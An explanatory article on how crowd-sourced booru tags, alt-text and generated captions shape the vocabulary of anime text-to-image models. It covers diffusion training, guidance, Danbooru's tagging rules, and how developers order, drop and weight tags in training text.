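# How crowd-sourced tags and captions become the vocabulary of generative models

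## How an image model learns words from labeled pictures

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. It learns to connect words with what they depict from training images that come with text, and many of the people who wrote that text were not thinking about AI. Hobbyists wrote some of it as tags, short standardized labels such as "1girl" or "red hat" that let other fans search a collection of drawings. Web authors wrote some as alt-text, the words in a page's code that stand in for an image. Developers also use captioning models to generate image descriptions in bulk.

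Danbooru, the best-known source of tags, opened in May 2005 as a site for anime-style art and held more than ten million images by December 2025. Sites where users write and edit tags together are called boorus after it. A research dataset of Danbooru images up to the end of 2017 held 2.94 million images with 77.5 million tags, and the 2021 edition held 4.9 million images with about 162 million tags. In October 2022, the company NovelAI acknowledged that it had trained its image generator on Danbooru. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes an anime model of the same name, which is free to download and was also trained on Danbooru. CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org released version 1.0 of their anime model, Anima, in July 2026, according to the dates in ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima*.

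### Training by removing noise

Most of these generators are diffusion models. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, gave an early account of how to train one on captioned images. The loop is short:

1. Take an image and its text from the training set.
2. Pick a noise level at random and add that much random noise to the image. At the lowest levels the picture looks slightly grainy. At the highest only static remains.
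3. Give the network the noisy image, the noise level and the text, and have it predict the noise.
4. Compare the prediction with the real noise, and adjust the network's weights a little to shrink the error.

In symbols, write x₀ for the clean image, ε for the noise, t for the noise level and c for the text. The noisy image and the error are then

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

error = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

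where a_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level rises, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the user starts the network on pure static. It predicts the noise, the program subtracts a part of it, and the two repeat this until an image remains. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, used 1,000 noise levels for their general-purpose model and worked on a compressed version of the image. Most leading systems now train with flow matching, according to Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*. This is a close relative of the method above, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image. The text plays the same part in both.

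Engineers call supplying the text in step 3 "conditioning", meaning that the output comes to depend on the text. The network uses the text only as far as it lowers the error. The tag "red hat" adds almost nothing when the noise is light and the hat is still visible, but it helps a good deal when heavy noise has nearly hidden the hat. The network learns how images with that text tend to look, including anything else those images share, without any step in the loop defining a word.

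A model also learns some concepts faster than others. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on 32-by-32-pixel drawings of colored shapes and varied how much red differed from blue and large from small. The more a concept changed the pixels, the fewer training steps the model needed to learn it. By the same logic, a tag for an earring should take longer to learn than a tag for a snowy background, although the experiment used plain shapes and not tags.

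### Turning text into numbers

Because the image network cannot process text directly, a text encoder first splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and turns each one into a list of numbers. The image network uses these lists at many of its layers. Nichol and colleagues trained an encoder of about 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) together with the image network, while many later developers used an encoder that had already been trained.

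For years the usual text encoder came from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for captions. CLIP's training rewards a high match score between an image and its own caption and a low score between an image and other images' captions. *oboro* (2025) puts CLIP's training set at 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP therefore also learns what words mean from labels, mostly ones from the web. SDXL uses two CLIP encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 added T5, a language model trained on text alone, because CLIP handles complex sentences poorly. Anima uses a small general language model, Qwen-3 0.6B, according to Comfy Org's *Anima Base v1 ComfyUI workflow example*.

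Researchers have not settled how much a text encoder needs to learn from text before pictures are introduced. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that chatbot-style language models did worse than T5 when the image network received only their last layer's output. Zeng and colleagues got their best results from newer relatives of T5, and found that a larger encoder did not reliably beat a smaller one.

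Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, went furthest, leaving out prior language training altogether. Their model, Halcyon, learned only from about 100 million image-caption pairs. It builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, rather than by diffusion. The version with 1.6 billion parameters scored 35.3 on a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. A diffusion model with a ready-made Qwen3 encoder scored 41.0 and needed 275 times as much computing, counting the language model's own training. Adding text-only training to Halcyon did not improve its pictures. These results suggest that labels alone can supply a usable vocabulary, although the distance measure compares large batches of images and so is a weak guide to whether any one unusual word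 produces the right image.

### Guidance

A model that has learned a word may still follow it only loosely. The standard remedy is guidance, in full classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the developer blanks the whole text for a share of the images (20% in GLIDE, 10% in Halcyon), so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without. At each step of making a picture, the program runs the network both ways and combines the results:

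guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

At one point in the noisy image, the network might predict a noise value of 0.20 with no text and 0.30 with the prompt "red hat". With the weight s at 1, the result is 0.30, the same as the prediction with the prompt. With s at 5, it is 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.70. Ho and Salimans used a weight w equal to s − 1, so w = 4 in their formula corresponds to s = 5 here.

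Guidance exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, but makes the pictures less varied. CircleStone Labs recommends a guidance setting of 4 to 5 for the base version of Anima and 1 for a faster version, while Zeng and colleagues used 12 in their experiments. Many programs also let the user replace the empty text with a "negative prompt", which pushes the picture away from those words.

Guidance has no effect when a word doesn't change the network's prediction. If the network predicts 0.20 both with and without the prompt, the difference is zero, and multiplying it by five still gives zero. Park, Okawa and colleagues saw something similar in training, where guidance began to help only after the model had internally learned to vary one concept independently of another.

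### Fine-tuning and adapters

Few people train an image model from scratch. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, changing some or all of its weights. Illustrious is a fine-tuned version of SDXL, and Park, Koh and colleagues list several other anime models fine-tuned from SDXL. Park and colleagues kept SDXL's architecture, including its CLIP encoders, and warn that Illustrious may share SDXL's limits. Fine-tuning also adds to a vocabulary the model already has. SDXL had learned something about the word "hat" before it was trained on Danbooru tags, so a user who types "hat" into Illustrious may draw on both rounds of training.

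An adapter is a small add-on file that teaches an existing model a new subject or style. The common type is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to them, stored as the product of two thin tables of numbers. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a full correction would have about 4.2 million entries. A LoRA of rank 32 instead uses two tables of 2,048 by 32, with about 131,000 entries in all, or 3% as many. Because there are so few numbers to train, a hobbyist can make an adapter from a modest set of pictures, with whatever labels they choose.

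### One picture, three labels

A drawing might show a girl in a red hat on a snowy bench, with a black cat asleep beside her. The text the model receives with it depends on where the developer found the drawing.

| Kind of text | What it might say | Why somebody wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Booru tags | 1girl, long hair, brown hair, red hat, blue scarf, sitting, bench, black cat, snow, outdoors | So that fans can find the drawing |
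| Web alt-text | "Winter Morning" art print, A4, free shipping | To stand in for the image on a shop page |
| Model-written caption | A digital illustration of a girl with long brown hair sitting on a snow-covered bench. She wears a red hat and a blue scarf, and a black cat sleeps to her left. | To train an image model |

The tags name the hat, the scarf and the cat but not how they are arranged, so the cat could just as well be on her lap. The alt-text would not help a model learn "cat". CircleStone Labs shows a similar case from real training data, in which the alt-text reads "For Sale: Others by Arun Prem", above a separate caption that describes an oil painting of three faceless, blue-skinned figures. The long caption gives positions and shows which color belongs to which object, provided the captioning model interpreted the image correctly. Zeng and colleagues produced their long captions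 by giving a vision-language model 168 million images and the single instruction "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph."

The kind of text a model is trained on also affects which prompts work later. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, training on long captions produced stronger models, but those models did worse on short prompts unless another program first expanded the prompt. CircleStone Labs trained Anima on tags, sentences and mixtures of both, and it advises people who prompt only in sentences to write at least two sentences.

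### When a word works in a prompt

An image model given the prompt "a black cat in a red hat" may leave out the hat for several reasons. Red hats may be too rare in the training images, which more pictures of them would fix. They may be common in the images but never mentioned in the accompanying text, so the model can't link the words to the hats. Fuller labels would fix that. Or the training images may show red hats only on girls, leaving the model unable to separate the hat from the girl. It would then need pictures of red hats on something other than girls.

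*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) tested these conditions one at a time. The training set had 1,000 images of each of 54 combinations of colored shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". With balanced data and full captions, prompts produced the right picture more than 90% of the time.

In the first experiment, accuracy fell slowly as one concept was made scarcer, then collapsed once the concept appeared in only about 1% of the images. The sharp drop is more likely to apply to other datasets than the 1% threshold is. A 2018 snapshot of Danbooru had about 28 tags per image, so at most some 2,800 of its 365,000 defined tags could appear in 1% or more of the images, and a threshold at that level would rule out nearly the whole vocabulary.

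Next, the researchers removed words from the captions without changing the images. When no caption gave the color of the shape at the back, the model drew that shape in the color named in the prompt about as often as it would by chance. It had seen the colors throughout training and drew them well enough, but the color word in the prompt did not control which one it used there.

To tie color to shape, the researchers arranged the data so that the shape at the back was blue exactly when it was a circle. Prompts then failed to produce a blue triangle or square there, but adding numbers fitted on example images to the encoded prompt worked moderately often. As the researchers added images of blue shapes that were not circles, accuracy on such shapes rose quickly, and accuracy on circles of other colors tended to rise a little too.

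Missing words in captions can also lead a model to link two concepts. Park, Okawa and colleagues trained a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in a growing share of the captions for red triangles. They then asked for a blue triangle, which the model had never seen. When the captions were complete, the model drew one. As more captions lost the word, the triangle turned purple and finally red. They compare this to strawberries, which people seldom call red, and show that a leading image model of the time produced a red strawberry when prompted for a "yellow strawberry".

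A model may be able to produce an image even when prompts for it fail. In another of their experiments, the target was a small blue circle, again a combination absent from training. Changing the model's internal numbers reliably produced it from about 6,000 training steps onward. Ordinary prompts took about 8,000 steps to work in some runs and never worked in others. The gap was wider with photographs of celebrities. Prompts for women in hats still failed after two million steps, while internal changes could produce them.

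Larger models fail in similar ways. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes how a dolphin's usual appearance can override a request for thorns on it, even in a model that can draw dolphins and thorns separately. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) uses the prompt "Earth is a purple planet" and defines failure as no difference between a batch of pictures made with the word "purple" and a batch made without it.

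## How Danbooru's volunteers decide what to tag

Someone who remembers a drawing of a pink-haired girl with a tripod can find it on Danbooru only if an earlier visitor tagged the hair and the tripod with the same words. To make that likely, volunteers have spent two decades writing definitions and rules for tags. Image models trained on Danbooru learn words as those volunteers used them, which is not always how people use them in prompts.

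### What a post records

A "post" on Danbooru is an uploaded picture together with its data. *Danbooru Tags Analysis (DuckDB Edition)* (2026), a database that draws on the site's records from May 2026, keeps each post's tags in five lists:

- General tags describe the content, such as "1girl" or "solo" (a single character).
- Character tags name the characters who appear.
- Copyright tags name the series or game the characters come from. Art that is not fan art gets "original".
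- Artist tags name whoever drew the picture.
- Meta tags cover the file and its handling, such as "highres" for a large image or "translation request" for one with foreign text.

The uploader must also rate the picture as general, sensitive, questionable or explicit. Gwern Branwen's *Danbooru2021*, which describes a series of datasets for machine learning, has only three ratings: safe, questionable and explicit. The letter "s" means "safe" in the older data and "sensitive" in the newer. A developer who combined the two without noticing would give the same label to pictures rated by different standards. Branwen also observed that uploaders who were unsure seemed to choose "questionable".

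### Why free tagging was not enough

People seldom pick the same word for the same thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues asked people to name things in five areas, including recipes and text-editing commands. In every area, two people favored the same term less than 20% of the time. The researchers recommended letting people reach each item through many different words.

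In 2004 the information architect Thomas Vander Wal coined the word "folksonomy" for the vocabulary that develops when people tag things freely, for their own later use, where others can see the tags. Such a vocabulary can become stable without anyone managing it. In *Usage Patterns of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, Golder and Huberman (2006) found that on Delicious, a site where people saved and tagged bookmarks, each tag's share of a page's tags hardly changed after roughly the first 100 people had saved the page. They attributed this partly to imitation and partly to shared knowledge.

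Danbooru users edit one shared list of tags for each post. If they disagree about whether a hairstyle counts as "twintails", the list can only include the tag or omit it. On Delicious, every user kept a separate set of tags for the same page, so a minority's word could keep a small, steady share of the page's tags. Branwen calls Danbooru's tags a folksonomy, but the volunteers tag largely for strangers and need rules that strangers can follow.

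Golder and Huberman also described problems that arise when people tag freely: a word can have several meanings, different words can mean the same thing, and people differ in how specific they are. Danbooru has a way to handle each problem. It adds a qualifier in parentheses to separate meanings, so "tanaka aya" is a freelance animator and "tanaka aya (ufotable)" is another animator of the same name who works with the studio Ufotable. Aliases merge words that mean the same thing, and implications add a broad tag whenever someone uses a narrow one.

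### Definitions and the visibility rule

Danbooru's users define most tags in its wiki, and many of the definitions are strict. A character has "twintails" only if the two pigtails include all the hair except the bangs and sidelocks. If any other hair hangs loose, the right tag is "two side up". "Thighhighs" reach the thigh, while "over-kneehighs" stop just above the kneecap.

The main principle for general tags is to describe what is visible. Under the wiki's guidelines, volunteers apply "lingerie" based on the garment's appearance and "music" when a character sings or plays an instrument. By the same principle, the copyright tag "nintendo" is for pictures that refer to the company's hardware, logo or staff, so an ordinary drawing of Mario does not qualify. Someone who types "nintendo" into a prompt hoping to get Mario is using the word in a way the wiki rules out, although a model may have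 learned the looser meaning elsewhere.

The principle suits people who did not make the picture. According to Fanlore, a wiki about fan communities, Danbooru's users frown on artists uploading their own work because they consider artists poor judges of how good their own work is. The person choosing the tags therefore usually has only the drawing and whatever the artist posted with it.

Some tags depend on more than what is visible in the picture. Taggers need outside knowledge to recognize a character or name the artist of an unsigned work, and some general tags require it too. "Seiyuu connection" marks a joke that works only for viewers who know that one actor voices both characters. "Tsundere" describes someone who starts out cold and gradually shows a warmer side, which a single drawing can only hint at. "What", for pictures that leave viewers baffled, is subjective according to the wiki.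 A model can learn from tags like these only whatever visual features the pictures share. When a theme is not objective enough for a tag, users can instead gather the pictures in a "pool", a collection with its own page.

### Aliases, implications and retired tags

In June 2024 Danbooru had 38,454 aliases and 24,569 implications, according to the *Danbooru Full Wiki Dataset*. The 50 newest aliases all appear to concern artists, who often use several account names. One of these aliases replaced "youtho" with "you sou". The same day, someone deleted it and created the reverse alias.

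Aliases let people searching the site find the same pictures with several different words, which is much of what Furnas and colleagues recommended. They help less with writing prompts, because Danbooru stores only the surviving tag and the replaced word is missing from the tag lists used to train models. A synonym that works in the site's search box may do little in a prompt, unless the model's text encoder learned it from other text or the developer built the aliases into the program.

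Implications work in one direction. Tagging a picture "holding tripod" also adds "holding" and "tripod", but tagging it "tripod" does not add "holding tripod", because the tripod may be standing on the ground. Of the 50 newest implications in June 2024, 35 connected a costume or version of a character to that character, nine connected a game to its series, and only five concerned a pose or an object. Volunteers were evidently putting much of their effort into organizing the names of characters and games.

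Volunteers also retire tags that prove too vague. "Striped" no longer has any posts, and its wiki page directs users to narrower tags such as "striped shirt" and "striped background". They also retired "garters" because people had used it for several kinds of band and strap.

### One drawing, from first tags to full list

Suppose a fan uploads a drawing of March 7th, from the game *Honkai: Star Rail*, in the outfit from her "Hunt" version. She stands in the snow with a tripod in one hand and a cat nearby. Her pink hair is in two pigtails, with some of it loose at the back. The drawing is imaginary, but the tag alias and implications used here were all active in June 2024.

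1. The uploader rates the drawing "general" and types ten tags, giving the artist's name as "you sou".
2. The alias changes "you sou" to "youtho".
3. Two implications add "holding" and "tripod", and another adds the tag for March 7th in any outfit.
4. Another user notices the loose hair and replaces "twintails" with "two side up".

| Category | What the uploader typed | What the post has now |
|---|---|---|
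| General | 1girl, pink hair, twintails, snow, cat, holding tripod | 1girl, pink hair, two side up, snow, cat, holding tripod, holding, tripod |
| Character | march 7th (hunt) (honkai: star rail) | march 7th (hunt) (honkai: star rail), march 7th (honkai: star rail) |
| Copyright | honkai: star rail | honkai: star rail |
| Artist | you sou | youtho |
| Meta | highres | highres |

The post now has 13 tags, which is few by Danbooru's standards. The uploader can ask for help by adding "tagme", which the wiki says "is automatically removed once the target post has reached 30 tags". Other users might then add "outdoors", "smile" or "looking at viewer". In spring 2026 only 2,306 posts had the "tagme" tag, but that count is a poor measure of how many lists are incomplete, because someone has to think of adding the tag.

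The software made four of the changes in this example and a person made one. The software can apply a rule to every post at once, but correcting an uploader's mistake about a hairstyle requires someone who knows the definition to look at the picture.

### Who can change a tag

Users can edit the tags on one another's posts, so a disagreement about a single picture usually starts with an edit. Someone who is unsure about a tag can ask in the comments or on the forum.

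Users also add to the vocabulary, sometimes quickly. On June 1, 2026, wiki pages for "bow-shaped food", "crown-shaped food", "flower-shaped food" and "cat-shaped food" appeared within four minutes of each other. A new tag starts with few posts, however, and older pictures of cat-shaped food do not get the tag until somebody adds it.

Changing every post with a given tag requires a more formal process, the bulk update request. *help:bur notice*, a help page from a smaller booru, describes the format. A user writes a command such as "alias", "imply", "rename" or "nuke" (delete), and the site opens a forum topic where others discuss the request and vote on it. Danbooru uses the same kind of request, and its administrators generally make the final decision.

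Some early choices have become too hard to undo. Danbooru puts the family name first for many Japanese characters, as in "saotome ranma". An old help page says that users may curse the site for not standardizing on the given name first, but that it is too late to change.

Moderators also control which pictures stay, because the site deletes uploads that they do not approve in time. Wiki editors flag accounts that post AI-generated art, and on June 1, 2026 they created at least three pages with the instruction "Do not upload". This should keep some AI-generated pictures out of later training sets, but only those that somebody recognizes.

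### What the search purpose favors

Fans often search for a character, and the wiki describes characters by features that tell them apart. The twins Sora and Luna, from the series *Beast Tamer*, both have blonde hair with a flower in it, but Sora's flower is a closed or partly open bud and Luna's is open. Descriptions of other characters list hair color, hair length, eye color and clothing, with links to the matching tags.

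Danbooru's most common tags mostly describe characters. Of the top 50 in June 2024, six were meta tags and two were copyright tags. Two of the remaining 42, "simple background" and "white background", described plain backgrounds. The other 40 covered how many characters there were, what they looked like, what they wore and what they were doing. None of the 50 named a plant, animal, building or landscape, although "animal ears" was on the list.

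Volunteers can easily agree on these features. Two people tagging the same drawing will probably both count one girl and see blue eyes. They may well disagree about why she is crying, and searchers are less likely to need to know that.

Tags are worst at recording relations between characters. A tag applies to the whole post, so "holding tripod" on a drawing of two girls does not show which one is holding it. Volunteers know about this limit, and for comics the wiki restricts viewpoint tags such as "from side" to posts with a single character, presumably because each panel may have a different view. The tag "yuri" covers romance between female characters whether or not the feeling is mutual. A user can add "couple" when it is, but when it isn't, neither tag shows who loves whom.

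Tags rarely record causes, for similar reasons. More than 88,000 posts have the tag "bandaid", which records the bandage but not the accident. A volunteer could add a tag for a fall or a fight if the drawing showed one, but the tag list would not connect it to the bandage.

Volunteers' interests limit Danbooru's tags for nature and art history more than the tag format does. Volunteers could tag every tree by species, and Danbooru does have tags for scenery and still lifes. But people who come for anime characters have less reason to distinguish an oak from an elm than a bud from an open flower in Sora's hair. The wiki describes "surreal" art mainly by its dreamlike look and strange combinations of things, which helps people find odd drawings but would not teach a model much about the Surrealists.

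Even within the subjects volunteers care about, they leave out much that is visible, and the omissions affect training in their own way.

### How large and how uneven the vocabulary is

Nyanko Devs' dataset *Danbooru2026* contains more than 11 million still images from the site, with post numbers up to 11,740,611. It adds over 4.5 million images to the group's 2023 edition.

Danbooru's vocabulary grew from 365,000 tags at the end of 2018 to 1.32 million in June 2024, though the two counts may differ in whether they include unused tags. During 2018 the site gained about 32,000 tags and 393,000 images, or one new tag for every 12 new images. Many tags are names of artists and characters. The wiki had about 189,000 pages in June 2024, so at most one tag in seven had a page, and some of those pages were empty.

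A few tags are extremely common. JackBinary's *Danbooru Tag Wiki Vector DB* (2026) gives these counts for May 2026:

| General tag | Posts |
|---|---|
| 1girl | 7,884,730 |
| solo | 6,603,611 |
| long hair | 5,804,917 |
| looking at viewer | 4,565,846 |

The tag "1girl" is on roughly 70% of posts. Below the top, post counts fall gradually at first, then much further. In June 2024, the tenth most common tag across all categories had 2.1 million posts and the fiftieth had 815,000. By May 2026, 9,322 general tags had both a wiki page and at least 1,000 posts, which is a substantial descriptive vocabulary, although a tag with 1,000 posts is on only about 0.01% of the collection.

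Tags for names are spread just as unevenly. *Touhou*, a series of shooting games with a large cast, had 1.04 million posts in spring 2026, or about one in eleven of all posts. The cat bus from the film *My Neighbor Totoro* had 111, and Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings* had 13. With so few examples of Gollum, a model trained on this collection would probably need earlier training on other data to produce a good likeness of him.

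### How other sites differ

Boorus for other fandoms run similar software but have different priorities. e621, which grew out of Danbooru's code, specializes in furry art (drawings of animals with human traits), and its users put more work into tagging species. According to e621's *cheatsheet*, "wolf" implies "canid", the dog family, so a search for "canid" also finds wolves. Users can combine up to 40 tags in one search, as e621's *Help* explains, so it is worth tagging details that would be of little use alone.

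Derpibooru, a site for *My Little Pony* art, permits a very wide range of content and expects users to hide what they dislike by filtering out tags. Danbooru's blacklist works similarly. Filters give volunteers a reason to tag things that nobody wants to look for, because a spider picture without the tag will still appear for someone who has blocked spiders.

Users of Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post their own work, treat tags mainly as search keywords but also use tags to say what they think of a picture, according to pixiv's *The Word "Tag" as the Tag*. Danbooru leaves less room for reactions. Its wiki page for the tag "what" lists a series of Japanese phrases as other names for it, including "the artist is ill" and "let's build a hospital here".

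The same tag can mean different things on Pixiv and Danbooru. A character's official designer may tag a drawing of the character "original" on Pixiv, since the character is the designer's own work. Danbooru's rules require the series name instead. A developer who trained a model on both sites' tags without reconciling them would teach it two meanings of "original".

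## How a tag list becomes training text

A finished Danbooru post has five lists of tags, but a text encoder takes a single string. A developer's program therefore joins the lists, and it usually builds a slightly different string each time the same picture comes up during training. The developer chooses which tags come first, which ones the program leaves out and how much each picture counts. These choices affect which prompts work later, but developers have seldom tested them one at a time.

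### Putting the tags in order

Park and colleagues, who made Illustrious, borrowed their order from NovelAI: person count, character names, rating, general tags, artist, score, year. The score is a phrase such as "good quality", which stands for a range of user scores, and the year is one of five words from "oldest" (up to about 2017) to "newest" (about 2023). The imaginary drawing of March 7th might become:

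*1girl, march 7th (hunt) (honkai: star rail), march 7th (honkai: star rail), general, pink hair, two side up, snow, cat, holding tripod, holding, tripod, youtho, good quality, newest*

The published order has no field for the series or for meta tags such as "highres", but some meta tags evidently got in. The sample text for a drawing of Remilia Scarlet, a *Touhou* character, includes "bad id" and "bad pixiv id". On Danbooru, these tags mean that the link to the original post is dead. The drawing doesn't show whether the link works, so a model can learn only accidental associations from those tags.

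With a fixed order, each tag usually follows the same kinds of tags. In CLIP, the encoder Illustrious uses, the numbers for a word depend on its position and on the words before it. If a character's name nearly always follows "1girl", it produces similar numbers each time, which should make it easier for the model to link the name to the character's looks. But a prompt in another order produces numbers less like those in training. Park and colleagues believe the fixed order works like instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on example requests so that it learns to follow new ones. They report no comparison with a random order. Version 0.1 of Illustrious used the fixed order and still confused the profession "doctor" with a character.

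Other developers chose different orders. In *Asuka-FM*, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) trained a small anime model on 337,000 Danbooru pictures, using one consumer graphics card. They put the general tags last and shuffled them on every pass through the data so that the model would not learn from their order. CircleStone Labs also allows any order within each of Anima's fields.

| Model | Order of fields |
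|---|---|
| Illustrious | person count, character, rating, general tags, artist, score, year |
| Asuka-FM | person count, character, series, artist, rating, quality, year, general tags |
| Anima | quality, meta, year and rating tags (in any order), person count, character, series, artist, general tags |

All three put the person count just before the character and agree on little else. Keeping to one order may matter more than which order a developer chooses, if order matters much at all.

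### Keeping the tags true to the picture

Cropping an image for training can make a correct tag wrong. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of a monarch tagged "crown". A square crop around the center may cut off the head, but the tag stays in the text, so the model is trained on the word "crown" paired with a picture of a robe.

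Ossa and colleagues found that cropping at random positions helped only slightly. They instead sorted pictures by shape and trained on one shape at a time, so the program usually trimmed fewer than 32 pixels. This is one of the few choices in these recipes that developers compared with an alternative, although they give no figures for how well the model learned.

Rodrigo González and colleagues returned to square crops because training is faster when all pictures are the same size. They also gave the network the crop's position in the full picture. The text can still mention a crown outside the crop, but the network can use this position to learn that crowns tend to be near the top.

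Long tag lists have to fit the encoder too. CLIP takes about 75 word pieces at a time, and a name like "march 7th (hunt) (honkai: star rail)" uses many of them. Ossa and colleagues encoded long lists in parts and joined the results.

### Leaving tags out on purpose

Few users type as many tags in a prompt as Danbooru's volunteers attach to an image. If a model has trained only on each post's full tag list, its four-tag training examples come from very plain drawings or from posts that nobody finished tagging. A four-tag prompt may then produce a picture like those.

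Tag dropout randomly leaves out some of an image's tags during training. The text "1girl, red hat" can then accompany crowded street scenes as well as plain portraits, so the model learns to associate a short list with both simple and detailed images.

Park and colleagues used several levels of dropout. Each time a picture comes up, the program picks a level at random. Here is how it works out for a picture with 28 tags, about the average in the 2018 snapshot of Danbooru, and for one with 60:

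| Chance | Tags kept | Out of 28 | Out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% of the list, but at least 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 20% | 40% of the list, but at least 15 | 15 | 24 |
| 10% | at most 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4% | at most 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 36% | not stated, presumably all | 28 | 60 |

In the first row, 30% of 28 is 8.4, so the minimum of 10 applies. The four stated chances add up to 64%. Park and colleagues do not say what happens in the remaining 36% of cases, but they describe the levels as running up to "full tags", so the program probably keeps the whole list.

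On that reading, a picture with 28 tags keeps about 17 on average, and an ordinary tag such as "red hat" appears in the text 60% of the time. Training for version 1.0 of Illustrious went through the data eight times, so a 28-tag picture had about a 70% chance of appearing at least once with six tags or fewer. Training for version 2.0 went through the data twice, which lowers the chance to 26%.

When "red hat" drops out, the hat is still in the picture, and the network has to predict it from the remaining tags. It therefore learns to add plausible details that the text does not mention. This is why a short prompt can produce a full picture, and why leaving a word out of a prompt does not keep what it names out of the image. Park and colleagues still recommend detailed prompts.

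Light dropout would help much less with short prompts. *Experimental Training code with Full Finetune and LoRA Support*, a forum post by an Anima user, describes code that imitates the developer's methods. By default, the code drops 10% of the tags and always keeps at least three. A list of 28 tags would usually keep about 25, so the model would almost never train on a short version of a long list. These settings are the user's own. CircleStone Labs says prompts need not list every relevant tag because Anima trained with random dropout, but it gives no rate for ordinary tags.

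### Names, paraphrases and filler

Park and colleagues always kept explicit tags and kept character and artist names with a set probability, while dropping other tags as usual. Suppose the text for the March 7th drawing loses her name but keeps "1girl, pink hair, snow". The network may then treat her face and clothes as part of what "pink hair" means. If the name stays, the network can link those features to it.

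They report that this made characters more distinct and helped the model learn them faster, even when it trained on fewer pictures at a time. As a side effect, the model sometimes drew a specific character that the prompt had not named.

The program also reworded some tags so that the model would learn ordinary English versions, such as "one girl" for "1girl". This restores some of the variety that Danbooru's aliases remove. But rewording can also introduce errors, as in Park and colleagues' example, where "1girl, 1boy" becomes "one girl, single women" and the boy is lost. That may only be a mistake in the write-up, but a program that made the same change would train the model on a wrong count.

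The most unusual step was to add random strings of letters and digits to the text. Some features of a picture, such as a yellow tint from an old scanner, have no tag. The network will link the tint to whatever words are present, often "1girl", a very common tag. If the text for tinted pictures also contains "x7k2", the network can link the tint to that string instead. Users never type "x7k2", so the tint should appear less often in their pictures.

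For this to work, the same string has to appear with many pictures that share the feature. Park and colleagues assigned strings to some features they had noticed the model failing to learn. They also say that random strings can capture features nobody has identified. This claim is harder to explain, because a string that appears with only one picture mainly helps the model memorize that picture.

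A fault in Illustrious gives the idea some indirect support. CLIP needs input of a fixed length, so the program fills out short texts with meaningless padding. Park and colleagues found that the model had nonetheless stored information about composition in the padding. This interferes with guidance, which compares the prompt with an empty text. The empty text has far more padding than a long prompt, so the program exaggerates the effect of the padding as well as that of the words. Park and colleagues saw less of the problem when they used less padding, and they recommend that developers mask the padding during training.

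### How much of the Illustrious recipe was tested

Park and colleagues had people vote on pictures from competing models, and they used software to measure how closely generated characters matched the originals. Both methods compare whole models. Even comparing one version of Illustrious with the next cannot isolate a single choice, because so much changed between them:

| Version | Training images | Image size (pixels) | Images per update | Passes through the data | Dropout levels and filler strings | Text |
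|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 million | 1024 × 1024 | 192 | 20 | no | tags |
| 1.0 | 10 million | 1536 × 1536 | 128 | 8 | yes | tags |
| 1.1 | 12 million | 1536 × 1536 | 512 | 4 | yes | tags and sentences |
| 2.0 | 20 million | 1536 × 1536 | 512 | 2 | yes | tags and sentences, several captions per image |

If version 1.0 handles short prompts better than version 0.1, dropout or the extra 2.5 million images could plausibly explain the improvement. The claims about tag order, protected names, paraphrases and filler strings are all based on the developers' own reported observations. The reasoning behind dropout is the strongest of these because it follows directly from how training works. But nobody has shown that these particular percentages are better than simpler ones.

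### Giving rare tags more weight

Dropout leaves rare tags far less common than "1girl". When training NovelAI Diffusion V3 on about six million images, Ossa and colleagues changed how much each picture counts. Their program tracks how often tags occur within certain types. If a picture has a tag that is overly common for its type, the program multiplies the training error by a smaller number, so the picture changes the model less. It may use a larger number for a picture with a rare tag.

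They give no formula, so the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Common artist | Rare artist |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the dataset | 20,000 | 50 |
| Error per picture | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weighted error per picture | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total for the artist | 1,000 | 10 |

Without the weights, the totals would be 2,000 for the common artist and 5 for the rare one, a ratio of 400 to 1. The weights reduce that ratio to 100 to 1.

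Comparing tags within a type matters because an artist's tag with 20,000 pictures is very common for an artist but rare next to "long hair". If the program ranked all tags together, it would treat nearly every artist's name as rare and raise the weight of pictures by artists who already have plenty.

Rodrigo González and colleagues do give a formula, which has no types:

weight = 1 + the average, over the picture's tags, of ln(N / (n + 1))

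N is the number of pictures in the dataset (337,000), n is the number with the tag, and ln is the natural logarithm. A tag on about 13.5% of the pictures contributes 2 to the average. The tag for an artist with 33 pictures contributes about 9.2.

A picture with that artist's tag and three tags worth 2 each has a weight of 1 + (2 + 2 + 2 + 9.2) / 4 = 4.8. If it instead has the artist's tag and 27 tags worth 2 each, its weight is 1 + (27 × 2 + 9.2) / 28, or about 3.26. A picture with 28 tags worth 2 each would get 3, so in a long list the rare artist adds only about 9%. Rodrigo González and colleagues lengthened their lists with tags from a tagger, a model that predicts tags for an image, which probably weakened the effect further.

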